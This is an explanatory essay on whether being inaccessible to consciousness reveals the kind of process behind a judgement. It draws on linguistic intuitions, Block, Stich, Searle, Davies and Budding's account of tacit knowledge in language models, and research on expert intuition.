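# Whether inaccessibility to consciousness can show what kind of process produced an AI system's output

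## What does it mean to identify a process by its inaccessibility?

Native speakers can usually tell when a sentence is wrong, but often cannot say why. An English speaker who hears "She seems sleeping" understands and rejects it immediately, but may only be able to say that it sounds off. Philosophers and psychologists have often treated this kind of inability as a clue to the mental process behind the judgement. On this view, a judgement that someone cannot give reasons for came from a special sort of process, such as intuition, association, or something that works below the level of belief. The same reasoning could be applied to an artificial intelligence (AI) system that gives an answer and cannot report how it got there. Whether the reasoning is sound depends on what, if anything, the inability shows about the process that produced the judgement or answer.

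The speaker's verdict could have several quite different causes. Gross's *Linguistic Intuitions*, the source of the example, points out that sentences can sound bad for any number of reasons. Some break a rule of the grammar. Others, such as "The cheese the mouse the cat chased ate smelled", break no rule, and linguists attribute the problem to the load on memory. A sentence can also sound bad because the speaker has had limited exposure to others like it. LibreTexts' *Intuition* reports that the linguist Peter Culicover judged the pattern "it doesn't matter the N" (where N stands for a noun) ungrammatical, although a large corpus of American English contains a dozen or more examples of it.

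Theorists also disagree about the ordinary case. The philosopher Michael Devitt gave the name "the voice of competence" to the view that knowledge of a language by itself supplies the information behind the verdict, so that speakers have privileged access to facts about their language simply by being competent in it. Devitt rejects this view. As Gross describes his proposal, speakers reach these verdicts with the same general-purpose judgement they use on anything else, much as people who live among certain plants become fairly reliable judges of them. Gross suggests instead that, in some cases, mechanisms that monitor language for errors may send a signal when, for instance, the incoming words don't match what the listener expected, and that this signal may help cause the judgement.

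A speaker who can say only that the sentence sounds wrong has given no help in choosing between these accounts. Evidence that does bear on the choice came from elsewhere. Gross and Jennifer Culbertson collected judgements from people with differing amounts of training in linguistics, from none at all up to practising syntacticians, and found a high degree of agreement. Devitt's account predicts more divergence, since on that account a speaker's theories colour the verdict. (One group did stand apart, people with no exposure at all to the sciences of the mind, and the experimenters guessed that this group had misunderstood the task. Devitt has replied to the study.)

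### Conscious access and experience

"Consciousness" is too loose a word for what the speaker lacks. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) argued that the word covers several different things, and that people go wrong by reasoning about them as if they were one. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state has it when there is something it is like to be in that state, as with a pain or a smell. Block concedes that no one can define it without circularity, so he points to examples instead. Conscious access is a functional notion. A content is consciously accessible when it is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. Block gives report the least weight of the three and does not require it, because a chimpanzee may well have access to what it perceives even though it cannot talk about it.

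Block uses blindsight to separate access from experience. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex insist that they see nothing in part of the visual field, but when an experimenter makes them guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, they guess well. The information affects the guess, but the patient cannot use it as a premise or act on it unprompted, so it is not accessible in Block's sense. Block then imagines a patient who learns to guess at will. Knowledge of the line now pops into the patient's thoughts, as the solution to a problem sometimes does, but the patient still denies any visual experience of it. This patient would have access without experience. Block knows of no actual case and claims only that the idea is coherent. The reverse also seems conceivable to Block, as in an animal that still has experiences after brain damage has destroyed its centres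 of reasoning and rational control.

A speaker who rejects "She seems sleeping" may well feel something. Gross allows that an error signal can come with a felt sense of badness, at least when the listener is paying attention to it. The speaker also has access to the verdict, and can state it and act on it. But the speaker cannot report or reason about how the verdict arose, and this is a lack of access, whatever the experience is like. Because access is a functional notion, we can ask what a machine has access to even if it may have no experiences.

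### Results, steps and degrees of inaccessibility

Psychologists distinguished a result from the steps that produced it well before Block wrote. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) borrows an example from the psychologist George Miller. When people are asked for their mother's maiden name, the answer comes quickly, but when asked how they came up with it, they can say little more than "it just came to me". An inaccessible process is one whose steps the system cannot report or reason about, even if it can report the result.

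Whether a process is accessible to consciousness depends on the level of detail at which its steps are described. A person who works out 17 × 6 mentally can report multiplying 10 by 6, then 7 by 6, and adding 60 to 42, but usually can't explain how they got 42. Probably no human process is accessible at every level of detail. Comparing the accessibility of two processes therefore requires describing both at the same level, or the comparison will reflect little more than how detailed the questions about each one were.

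Steps that a person is not accessing at the moment also differ from steps that the person could not access at all. The philosopher Tyler Burge described someone who pictures a rainy night in Salisbury while the same mind works on philosophy outside awareness. The philosophical thoughts are not conscious then, though the thinker could bring them to consciousness at any moment. Burge meant this as an objection to Block, who had defined access by saying that a content must be "poised" for use. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* recounts that Block then switched to another definition, on which the mind must actually broadcast a content to its many subsystems. Stoljar thinks the change was a mistake, since Burge's example can be used against broadcasting too, and prefers to keep poise and add attention. The dispute is about what makes a state conscious now, but for the question of what a person could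 report, the philosophical thoughts in Burge's example are accessible even though the thinker is not accessing them.

Other processes seem to be out of reach however hard one tries. Nisbett and Wilson cite the psychologist George Mandler, who held that there are many systems we cannot bring into consciousness, including the deep structures of syntax. They caution that Mandler and the others who made similar claims cited no data on higher processes such as judgement, and were extending findings about perception and memory.

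Access can come and go. Block compares a thought to a family car, which is accessible now but won't be when someone else has taken it. Here, steps are inaccessible in principle when no prompting, effort or shift of attention would make them available to a system built as this one is. Education does not necessarily change that. A student may learn that "seem" does not take a bare "-ing" form, and so be able to give a good reason for rejecting the sentence, without gaining access to the steps that led to the rejection. Gross notes that trained linguists may come to feel that a sentence commits a particular violation, but warns that such feelings may be only theoretical hunches.

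An observer sees only that a person failed to give an account. Inattention, forgetting or the lack of a suitable word could each cause that failure, so the observer needs further evidence to conclude that the process was inaccessible.

### What a process kind is

Access concerns who or what can use information about a process, while the kind of a process is what it does to get from input to output. The usual way to make this precise is the vision scientist David Marr's scheme, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on levels of analysis. An information-processing system can be described at three levels: the function it computes (what output goes with what input, and why), the algorithm (the representations it uses and the operations it performs on them), and the physical implementation (in neurons or in silicon). Process kinds belong at the level of the algorithm.

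We can know what function a process performs without knowing which algorithm it uses. The encyclopedia's example is a chooser who picks the option with the highest expected value. The chooser might calculate and compare every expected value, pick the option whose most likely outcome pays best, or imagine a few possible outcomes for each option and average them. These methods often agree, and when they disagree, they do so in characteristic ways. In an invented case, one bet pays £10 with a probability of 0.6, another pays £8 with a probability of 0.9, and both otherwise pay nothing. Full calculation leads to the £8 bet, which is worth £7.20 on average against £6 for the other. Comparing only the most likely outcomes leads to the £10 bet. A chooser's errors can therefore be evidence of the method used, even if the chooser cannot describe it.

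Some philosophers of science object to treating the levels as independent layers. According to the encyclopedia, they see an algorithm as a useful simplification of a single mechanism that researchers must eventually describe as a whole. If these philosophers are right, researchers should look for process kinds differently, but they could still ask what the mechanism does with its input.

Four kinds of process will come up repeatedly. In rule application, a system applies a general instruction to anything that fits its conditions, as when English speakers form the plural of a made-up noun. In inference, it draws a conclusion from contents that support it, as when someone sees wet streets and concludes that it rained recently. In association, one item calls up another because the two have occurred together before. In retrieval, the system looks up an answer it has already stored, such as a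 maiden name. These kinds can overlap, since association can drive retrieval and a system can draw inferences by applying rules. Any of the four could lead someone to reject "She seems sleeping". The listener's mind might apply a rule about "seem", infer from never having met the phrase that people do not say it, register that these words do not normally occur together, or recall a teacher's correction.

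Whether a process is accessible can vary separately from what kind of process it is. A short computer program could multiply 17 × 6 by splitting it into 60 and 42, adding them, and displaying only 102. Adding a line of code to display the 60 and the 42 as well would not change how the program multiplies.

### Defining marks and evidential signs

Inaccessibility could identify a process as either a defining mark or an evidential sign. A defining mark is part of what it is to belong to a kind. Being unmarried is a defining mark of a bachelor, so every bachelor is unmarried. An evidential sign only makes membership more probable, as a fever does for infection, and it can be useful despite exceptions. Block's treatment of report illustrates the difference. Availability to reasoning and control is central to what Block means by access, while the ability to report is "often the best practical guide"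 to it, though this guide fails for chimpanzees, which cannot report.

We can define an "intuitive process" as any process with steps that are inaccessible to consciousness, and the speaker's verdict on the sentence will then count as intuitive. But we couldn't tell from that label whether the process used a rule, a memory or an association, so we would need a further argument to conclude that it was, for example, associative.

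Another entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science considers the more ambitious suggestion that cognition belongs to a person, as opposed to some part of the person's brain, only if the person is consciously aware of it. The entry points out in response that English speakers say "cute old purple house" and avoid "purple old cute house" without being aware that they are ordering adjectives. It seems natural to credit the speakers themselves with that ability.

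### A test for the sign

An evidential sign has to meet a quantitative standard. Let A and B be two kinds of process, and suppose for simplicity that one or the other produced the judgement. Write P(inaccessible | A) for the probability that the steps are inaccessible if the process was of kind A, and likewise for B. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

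odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(inaccessible | A) / P(inaccessible | B)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If it is far above 1, inaccessibility favours A, and if it is far below 1, inaccessibility favours B. If it is close to 1, the finding barely changes the odds between A and B.

In this example with invented numbers, A and B are equally probable at the outset, and 95 per cent of A processes are inaccessible but only 10 per cent of B processes are. The ratio of these rates is 9.5, and learning that a process is inaccessible raises the probability of A from 0.50 to about 0.90. If 90 per cent of B processes are inaccessible instead, and the rate for A stays the same, the ratio falls to about 1.06 and the probability of A rises only to about 0.51. The strength of inaccessibility as a sign of A therefore depends just as much on the B cases as on the A cases.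 A researcher who has studied many A processes and found nearly all of them inaccessible can easily overlook this, because the regularity seems strong.

The result also depends on the initial probability of kind A. If that probability is 0.10, the result is again only about 0.51, even with the favourable ratio of 9.5. When both kinds are mostly inaccessible, finding an accessible process is more informative than finding an inaccessible one. In the second example, 5 per cent of A processes and 10 per cent of B processes are accessible, so finding an accessible one lowers the probability of A from 0.50 to about 0.33.

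When a speaker rejects a sentence but can't say why, how much that inability shows depends on which explanations are being compared. It counts heavily against the explanation that the speaker deliberately applied a rule from a grammar book, because people can normally report something they have just done deliberately. If the choice is between a violation of unconscious grammar and an overloaded memory, the speaker would probably be unable to give a reason in either case, so the inability does little to favour either explanation. Gross accepts this, saying that our introspective access to the causes of our judgements is generally unreliable. To find the cause, linguists vary the sentences and the conditions and look for the best explanation of the resulting pattern of judgements.

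These probabilities are hard to estimate. To find out how often associative processes are inaccessible, a researcher needs a sample of processes identified as associative by some criterion other than inaccessibility. If the researcher instead classified processes by whether people could report their steps, the classification itself would produce a high ratio. A ratio found in people also can't safely be applied to AI systems, which may generate behaviour resembling ours in very different ways, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on AI consciousness. Even the human sample may not be uniform, since Gross doubts that linguistic intuitions all have a common origin, let alone intuitive judgements in general.

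## Does lack of conscious access set apart a kind of mental state?

Someone who rejects "She seems sleeping" believes that the sentence is wrong. Presumably, information about English stored in the person's mind led to this belief. It is less clear whether the person believes that information too. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1978) argued that speakers do not. He used "subdoxastic state" for a state that has content and helps cause beliefs but is not itself a belief. He held that lack of conscious access is one of two features that set these states apart from beliefs. Stich was classifying states rather than the processes that use them, so even if he is right, his distinction may have no bearing on kinds of process.

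### Stich's two features

Stich's first example is a speaker who can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones but cannot say how. The second comes from the vision scientist Bela Julesz, who filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with random black and white dots and showed one copy to each eye. When the copies were identical, viewers saw no depth. When Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section appeared in front of the rest or behind it. Because the dots were random, the only cue to depth was binocular disparity, the difference between where matching dots fall on the two retinas. Some part of the visual system must measure this difference, but viewers can say only that some dots look closer.

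In the third example, the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of the same face, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men regularly found the retouched face more attractive. They could not say why, and most could not find any difference between the photographs.

Cooperative adults who believe something will normally agree with it when asked, and will become aware of it when they think about it. Speakers do not do this with the rules of their grammar, and Stich remarks that writing a grammar would be far easier if they did. His claim is about what would happen in normal circumstances, so a repressed belief can still count as a belief if some mechanism is blocking the usual route to awareness. He is much more reluctant to accept beliefs that by their nature cannot become conscious.

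The photographs raise some doubt about this criterion. At least some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them, much as people think of their mother's maiden name when someone asks for it. Stich replies that the question about the name brings up a belief the person already had, while the question about the pupils leads them to form a new one, perhaps with the help of the earlier state. But in both cases the person can then report the fact, so access alone doesn't justify treating the cases differently.

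Stich therefore adds a second feature, inferential integration. Given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can serve as a premise in reaching almost any other, whereas subdoxastic states have far fewer connections. Suppose that a person's language system stores a certain rule, and the person comes to believe that if this rule holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The person will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, though a linguist who explicitly believes the rule probably will. Similarly, one of Hess's viewers who believed that the earlobes are larger in the retouched photograph would be unlikely to infer that several features are larger, because the information about the pupils, though in the viewer's mind, does not combine with that belief.

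### Harman's objection

Gilbert Harman had already defended a view on which this distinction seems to disappear. He noted that perceivers work out how far away things are from cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture, and he thought it natural to call this inference, just as we say that computers infer. Because the inference takes place before anything looks any particular way to the perceiver, its starting data cannot be visual experiences. Harman took the data to be the stimulations of the retina. Since perceivers use these stimulations as people use beliefs in inference, he saw some reason to say that perceivers believe them. The retinal stimulations would then count as beliefs, and so would everything inferred from them on the way to an ordinary belief.

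Stich accepts much of this. He thinks whether perception involves inference depends on how similar it is to standard cases of inference, not on whether the word "inference" sounds natural. Given the computer models of the time, he thought it plausible that perception and standard inference are essentially alike. But he rejects the assumption that only beliefs can take part in inference. If inference extends all the way to the retina, states that are not beliefs also take part in it.

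Stich argues that the distinction is more than verbal. If we called all these states beliefs, we would need a new name for the accessible and integrated ones, because they behave differently. He also notes that Harman could not say what a retinal stimulation is a belief *about*. Harman denied that ordinary perceivers believe anything about their retinas, and suggested that the content might be impossible to put into words. Stich thinks the content is simply that the retina is being stimulated in a certain way, and that the difficulty comes from crediting perceivers with a belief they cannot report and can hardly use.

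In his reply to Harman, Stich gives up any simple link between inaccessibility and a particular kind of process. He allows that inference may operate among inaccessible states as well as among accessible beliefs. He also leaves open how a speaker's mind uses its stored grammar. The mind might try to derive each sentence from the rules and accept it if the derivation succeeds, though Stich finds this wildly implausible for real speakers. A speaker's inability to explain a verdict on a sentence doesn't settle how the mind reached it.

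### Can access and integration come apart?

Stich ended by asking why conscious access and inferential integration go together, and offered only a hunch that it was no accident. If we understand access functionally, as availability for reasoning, part of the answer is a matter of definition, because a content that is available for reasoning is already integrated to some extent. But Stich describes access in terms of agreeing with a content and being aware of it, and someone could conceivably do both even if the content played no further part in their reasoning.

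The philosopher Declan Smithies discusses such cases in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a 2019 post on The Brains Blog. He starts from the idea that a person's beliefs ought to be consistent with one another, but it is not irrational to believe that a principle of syntax is false while one's language system represents it as true. He asks which feature of beliefs explains this difference. To test access and integration separately, he imagines two people who both represent a syntactic principle *p* and believe that if *p*, then Chomsky is mistaken.

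The first person's representation is accessible but isolated. They are disposed to judge that *p* when they consider it, but not to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies finds this irrational, because anyone who accepts that if *p*, then Chomsky is mistaken, and is ready to judge that *p*, is committed to the conclusion. He counts the representation as a belief despite its isolation because it creates this rational commitment.

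The second person's representation is inaccessible but integrated. This person is disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken, but not to judge that *p*. Smithies finds this irrational too because, other things being equal, someone who is not prepared to judge that *p* ought to refrain from drawing the conclusion. The representation therefore doesn't commit the person to inferring anything, and Smithies counts it as subdoxastic despite its integration.

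Smithies concludes that conscious accessibility sets beliefs apart from other states. He means something stronger than functional access. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to have a conscious experience of judging it to be true, so a creature without phenomenal consciousness would have no beliefs.

A critic could reject the verdict on the second person. If the representation guides inference and action just as a belief would, the person may have a belief but lack self-knowledge. Stich already allowed for beliefs that something keeps from awareness. Smithies could answer that a blocked disposition to judge is still a disposition, and that the second person has none. But such a mind would be very unusual, and our intuitions about rationality may not be a good guide to it. The first person, who says that *p* but never draws any conclusion from it, might be repeating a sentence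 rather than expressing a belief.

A reader of the post raised a different worry, suggesting that unconscious perception does give blindsight patients evidence once they learn that their guesses about what they cannot see are reliable. Smithies replied that their evidence is that they are inclined to guess a certain answer and that such guesses are usually right, both of which they can know in other ways. Smithies may be right about what justifies the patients' beliefs, but unconscious perception is still part of the explanation of their guesses, because it produces the inclination.

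Tim Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, doubt Stich and Smithies's shared assumption that the unconscious mind contains separate states corresponding to the beliefs we attribute to people. They discuss visitors to the Grand Canyon who are terrified of walking on thick glass above the drop, even though they sincerely say it is safe. Crane and Farkas think many such cases are better explained without appealing to belief, since emotions and preferences also affect what people do. On their view, a person has a great mass of unconscious dispositions, which we model in simplified form when we attribute particular beliefs.

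If Crane and Farkas are right, some states may be neither clearly beliefs nor clearly something else. But their examples are of people whose behaviour conflicts with what they say. These cases do not show that the measurement of binocular disparity, which nobody would call a belief, is also hard to classify.

### Searle's connection principle

Stich thought that the state that stores a rule of grammar can represent the rule, even though it is not a belief. John Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, denied that it could be a mental representation. He thought no mental states were inaccessible to consciousness even in principle, though cognitive scientists often appeal to such states to explain what people can do. According to his connection principle, every unconscious state that is really about something must be accessible in principle to consciousness.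 By consciousness he meant subjective awareness, which this report calls phenomenal consciousness.

The argument depends on what Searle calls aspectual shape. A thought represents its object in one way rather than another. Someone can think that the evening star is beautiful without thinking that the morning star is, although both are the planet Venus. Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reconstructs the argument from the version in Searle's 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. In slightly simplified form it runs:

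1. Some unconscious states really are about things. We use them to explain behaviour, and they could not explain it if we were speaking only metaphorically.
2. Any state that is really about something has an aspectual shape.
3. An unconscious state does not have its aspectual shape in itself. While it is unconscious it consists only of neurophysiology, and there is no aspectual shape at the level of neurons.
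4. Such a state can get its aspectual shape only from the fact that, if it were conscious, it would have that shape in itself.
5. Therefore, any unconscious state that is really about something could be conscious.

Searle's principle depends heavily on what "could" means. Kriegel notes that in the widest sense of possibility even an amoeba might be conscious, so that sense is too weak for Searle's purposes. He suggests reading the principle as requiring that the laws of psychology permit the state to be conscious. González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, explains the distinction Searle draws from the principle. A sleeping person's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is "shallow unconscious", because the person could bring it to mind. It would still be shallow unconscious if repression or brain damage prevented this. The rules that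 some linguists attribute to speakers are "deep unconscious", because speakers could never become aware of them by introspection. Searle accepts shallow unconscious states but holds that deep ones do not exist.

Searle wants cognitive science to change as biology did after Darwin, when explanations no longer had to appeal to purposes in nature. On his account, brain mechanisms, rather than a mental rule, cause a listener to reject sentences such as "She seems sleeping". These rejections fit a pattern that plays some useful part in the listener's life and that linguists can write down as a rule. Searle takes the rule to describe what the mechanisms achieve rather than a principle in the mind.

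### Replies to Searle

Critics have focused on Searle's claim that an unconscious state is nothing but neurophysiology. Jerry Hobbs, in *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness*, a commentary published with Searle's article, objected that this assumes the conclusion. If only neurons and conscious experience exist, it follows trivially that no unconscious rules operate at a level between them. Hobbs found no argument in Searle for the premise that only these two exist. A letter to The New York Review of Books, defending Steven Pinker's *Words and Rules* against Searle, makes a similar complaint. It points out that thousands of scientists use notions such as signals, codes and rules, which describe neither blind neurophysiology nor anything accessible to consciousness. The usefulness of these notions doesn't prove that such rules are mental, but it puts the burden on Searle to show that they describe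 nothing real.

Kriegel asks Searle how a *conscious* thought gets its aspectual shape. It might get it from a natural relation to its object, such as a causal one, but then an unconscious state could perhaps stand in the same relation and would not need to get its shape from a conscious one. Otherwise the shape comes from something non-natural, which few cognitive scientists would accept. Searle does have a reason to doubt that causal relations are enough. Whatever causes a belief about rabbits also involves undetached rabbit parts, so the causal relation doesn't seem to settle which of the two the belief is about. But, as Kriegel replies, Searle has not explained how consciousness settles it either.

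One can also give up the claim that unconscious states are really about things and still keep the explanations that use them. Kriegel describes a fish that detects a whale and flees. There may be no fact about whether the state in the fish's brain represents a whale or undetached whale parts. But the state still carries information about what is approaching, which may be enough to explain why the fish flees.

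Other critics doubt Searle's claim that an unconscious state can be mental because it could become conscious. In *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, Jürgen Schröder argues that only actual consciousness preserves aspectual shape, so a state doesn't gain that shape just because it could become conscious. González-Castán argues that Searle's own account threatens the shallow unconscious. On that account, a sleeping person's belief about the Eiffel Tower is as purely neurophysiological as the states that regulate the heart. Searle says the belief differs because it can cause conscious thoughts. González-Castán replies that a seed can produce a tree, but this gives us no reason to call the seed an unconscious tree.

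In *What Is the Connection Principle?*, Jerry Fodor and Lepore reply on behalf of linguistics in Chomsky's style, although they say that their "Chomsky" stands for any typical cognitive scientist. Their example is the proposition that a noun phrase is a "bounding node", which roughly means that it limits how far words can move when a speaker forms a question. Linguists of this school hold that everyone who learns English accepts this proposition unconsciously. Fodor and Lepore ask us to imagine a pill that makes the mental processes of learning and using a language open to introspection. Linguists would no longer be needed to discover the rules, since anyone could ask a speaker. But this would not make their theories false, because nothing in those theories implies that such a pill is possible or impossible.

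Searle therefore needs a version of the principle that conflicts with linguistics. Requiring only that some thought with the same content could be conscious creates no conflict, since linguists consciously think about bounding nodes. Fodor and Lepore conclude that Searle must mean that the same unconscious state could have been conscious. But becoming conscious usually changes what a state can cause, and what a state can cause helps determine what kind of state it is. The conscious state might therefore be a different one.

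Fodor and Lepore illustrate this with a word on the tip of the tongue. People who cannot quite recall a word correctly guess its first letter, number of syllables and stress pattern far more often than they would by chance. A standard explanation is that the mental representation of the word is active, but not active enough to become conscious. Representations above and below this threshold have very different effects, and being below it may be essential to the weaker state. Fodor and Lepore admit that this objection is technical. It shows how hard it is to say what "accessible in principle" means for a particular state, but it doesn't show that aboutness is independent of consciousness.

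The objection also complicates the pill thought experiment. If a state's effects change when it becomes conscious, speakers who took the pill might process sentences differently, and their reports might describe the new process rather than the old one.

Even if Searle is right and the state behind the listener's verdict is not mental, we still would not know from this how the mechanism works.

### Davies on tacit knowledge

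Inaccessibility could also have more than one cause. Zoe Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, discusses people who can play a piece on the piano but cannot describe their movements. The system that controls movement might work independently of the systems we can introspect, or it might store its information in a format we cannot put into words. Theorists have also suggested that we cannot introspect early vision because it uses a different kind of computation from the rest of thought. Only this last explanation links inaccessibility to a kind of process, and the pianist's inability to describe the movements gives us no reason to prefer it.

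In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a way of identifying tacit knowledge that does not depend on conscious access. Céline Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) explains his account and applies it to language models, which are trained to predict the next word of a text. Davies wanted tacit knowledge to fall between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge if it stores a statement of the rule and consults it. It merely conforms if its outputs fit the rule, whatever produced them. Conformity is too weak to count as tacit knowledge because different rules can fit the same behaviour. If every cat in a set of pictures has pointed ears and slitted pupils, a program that labels all the cats correctly conforms both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils. The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised a similar objection against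 Chomsky, asking how we could tell which of several adequate grammars guides a speaker.

Davies takes a group of inputs and outputs that follow one pattern and asks whether the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. If it does, he calls the process causally systematic with respect to that pattern.

Budding illustrates the idea with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". One version of the network might have a single component that contributes to every answer about the Eiffel Tower, however the sentence is worded. Another might have memorised each sentence separately. Both could give identical answers, but altering one component would change all the answers about the Eiffel Tower in the first version and only one in the second.

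Two further conditions complete the account. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, so that there is a pattern of meaning for the causes to match. And inputs with similar meanings must share some property that leads the system to process them in the same way, which Davies calls syntactic structure. (He is not referring to grammar.)

None of these conditions concerns what the system can report. A speaker who can state a rule and one who cannot may both have the common cause, and so may both have tacit knowledge of the rule in Davies's sense. Budding does distinguish tacit from explicit knowledge partly by how hard it is to find, but she means how much work an outside investigator must do to identify the rule, not how much access the system has to its own processing.

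### What Budding requires of a language model

Davies thought that a certain kind of neural network would fail his test. Such a network represents a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern varies with the context, so "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may produce a somewhat different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". Davies drew on the work of Paul Smolensky, who thought that such networks could model intuition. Davies argued that if nothing is common to all the patterns for "coffee", then nothing guarantees that they will all set off the same causal process.

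Budding answers by weakening the condition on syntactic structure. A modern language model converts each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a position in a high-dimensional space, where words with similar meanings are close together. Budding argues that the representations of similar inputs need only be close together, as long as the model then processes them in the same way. On her version of the account, a model has tacit knowledge of a fact if sentences that express the fact have nearby representations and the model's answers to them have a common internal cause. Humans need not be able to interpret that cause.

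Closeness alone does not show a common cause, because a model could still process two nearby inputs separately. Budding's evidence for one is an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. Such edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated answers alone, which is roughly what we would expect if one component contributed to all the answers about that fact. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and notes that a model may spread a fact over several layers. Another group also found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the method may not have located the component correctly.

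Davies's test separates a system that treats related cases together from one that has memorised each case separately. Even a clear result would leave part of the process unidentified. The common cause behind a model's answers about the Eiffel Tower could be a single stored fact that the model looks up, which would be retrieval rather than applying a general rule. To find out what the shared component does, we would need to test it on other cases.

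### What each view would let us infer

Suppose researchers showed that no speaker could ever become aware of the state that leads speakers to reject "She seems sleeping". Stich would have good reason to deny that the state is a belief, though he would also ask how isolated it is. Smithies could reach the same conclusion from inaccessibility alone. Searle could infer that the state is not mental and that no mental rule caused the judgment. None of them could draw these conclusions just because a speaker failed to explain the judgment, since all three are concerned with what a person could become aware of in suitable conditions.

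On Davies's account, the discovery would not show whether the speaker had tacit knowledge of a rule. It would not show anything about the algorithm on Stich's, Smithies's or Searle's account either. The listener's brain might treat every sentence with "seem" in the same way or compare each new phrase with remembered ones, and the state could be equally inaccessible in both cases.

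## Do intuitive judgements come from one kind of process?

Linguists call a native speaker's judgement about "She seems sleeping" a linguistic intuition. The word "intuition" also covers a nurse's sense that a baby has an infection, a chess master's sense that a move is good, and a philosopher's sense that some imagined act would be wrong. In each case the person can't say how they reached the judgement. If one kind of process produced all these judgements, we could infer a good deal about how a judgement was made from the person's inability to report the steps.

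### A category defined by what it lacks

*Biases of intuitive and logical thinkers*, an essay by pwno, a member of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, divides people into those who rely mainly on intuition and those who rely on explicit frameworks. When forum members discussed the essay, one reader offered the native speaker as an example of intuition that everyone would recognise. Another, Richard_Kennaway, accepted the example but objected to treating intuition as a category. Kennaway wrote that to call something an intuition is to say "I don't know how I know this", which has no implications for the mechanism. Kennaway called the concept "a non-apple sort of thing", since pears and bicycles are both non-apples and we learn very little about either from that fact.

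Kennaway also pictured awareness as a circle of light with darkness beyond it, and asked whether there was any good reason to think different mechanisms operate inside and outside the circle. The edge of the circle moves, and even when people are aware of a thought, they are not aware of what produces it.

Academics often define intuition by the absence of conscious reasoning. In *Where Philosophical Intuitions Come From*, De Cruz quotes a definition by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which intuitive judgements do not come from explicit reasoning that a person can consciously observe, but from "an underground process, of whatever kind". This leaves the kind of process open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intuition* (2012, revised 2024) considers a similar definition, on which an intuition is a belief that someone forms without consciously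 inferring it from another belief, and finds it much too broad. It would include the beliefs people form when they see that a cup is red or remember what they had for breakfast.

However, a negative definition doesn't prove that the members of a category are varied. Chemists once grouped helium, neon and argon together as "inert" gases because they would not react with other elements. The atoms of all three turned out to have a full outer shell of electrons, which explains why they don't react. Intuitions might likewise share a mechanism that explains why people cannot report it, but this has to be tested empirically.

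### The case for several mechanisms

The philosopher Jennifer Nado, however, argues in *Why Intuition?* (2014) that on the evidence, the states philosophers call intuitions are probably a very mixed group, generated by several kinds of process that are fundamentally different in psychological or neuroscientific terms. Philosophers had been arguing about whether intuition is reliable enough to serve as evidence. Nado thinks this is a mistake, because they could find that one type of intuition is trustworthy and still learn almost nothing about whether another type is. She thinks they should investigate particular types instead.

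De Cruz's examples show that intuitive judgements can come from varied sources. Three-month-old infants look longer when a solid object falls apart for no visible reason, which suggests that they have expectations about how objects behave. Adults attribute beliefs and motives to other people without effort, an ability that also begins to develop in infancy. A mathematician's sense that a theorem is provable is just as effortless, but only people with years of training have it. De Cruz follows the philosopher Robert McCauley in separating "maturationally natural" abilities, which nearly every child acquires without special teaching, from "practised natural" ones, such as reading or playing the guitar, which become fluent only through long practice. A person may be equally unable to explain either sort of judgement by introspection.

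Some of these judgements are much more reliable than others. Many people expect a ball dropped by a runner to fall straight down, but it keeps moving forward as it falls. People detect deception better, however, when they rely on intuition than when they deliberate. De Cruz cites a meta-analysis that found no overall advantage for either intuition or deliberation. We would expect this variation in reliability if Nado is right, but a single mechanism could also produce it if it had better information about some subjects than others. Differences in reliability are therefore weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than differences in how abilities develop.

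The Stanford Encyclopedia entry narrows the category by setting aside the judgements of nurses and firefighters. It assumes, while noting Nado's doubts, that the intuitions of interest to philosophers form a single psychological kind. On the account it favours, having an intuition is a distinctive conscious state in which a proposition seems true, much as one line in an optical illusion still looks longer than the other even after someone has measured both. This would give intuitions a positive feature in common. But the philosopher Timothy Williamson reports finding no such state in himself, only a conscious inclination to believe. Even if the state exists, it is part of the experience of having the intuition, and quite different processes could produce it, just as sight and touch can each convince someone that a table is flat.

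### Recognition and the feeling of being right

Herbert Simon, who worked in both psychology and AI, proposed a single mechanism for the intuitions of experts. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. This is retrieval, one of the kinds of process described earlier. Simon wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The idea grew out of his work on chess with William Chase. After seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, a master could put most of the pieces back in their places, but did little better than a beginner when the pieces had been arranged at random. Simon concluded that masters have learned tens of thousands of patterns that occur in play, and that their memories are not unusual in general. A good move comes to mind because it belongs with a familiar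 pattern.

Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the successes of fire commanders and nurses, adopted Simon's account in a joint paper in 2009. They agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the environment contains regular connections between cues and outcomes, and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions far better than stock picking or long-term political forecasting.

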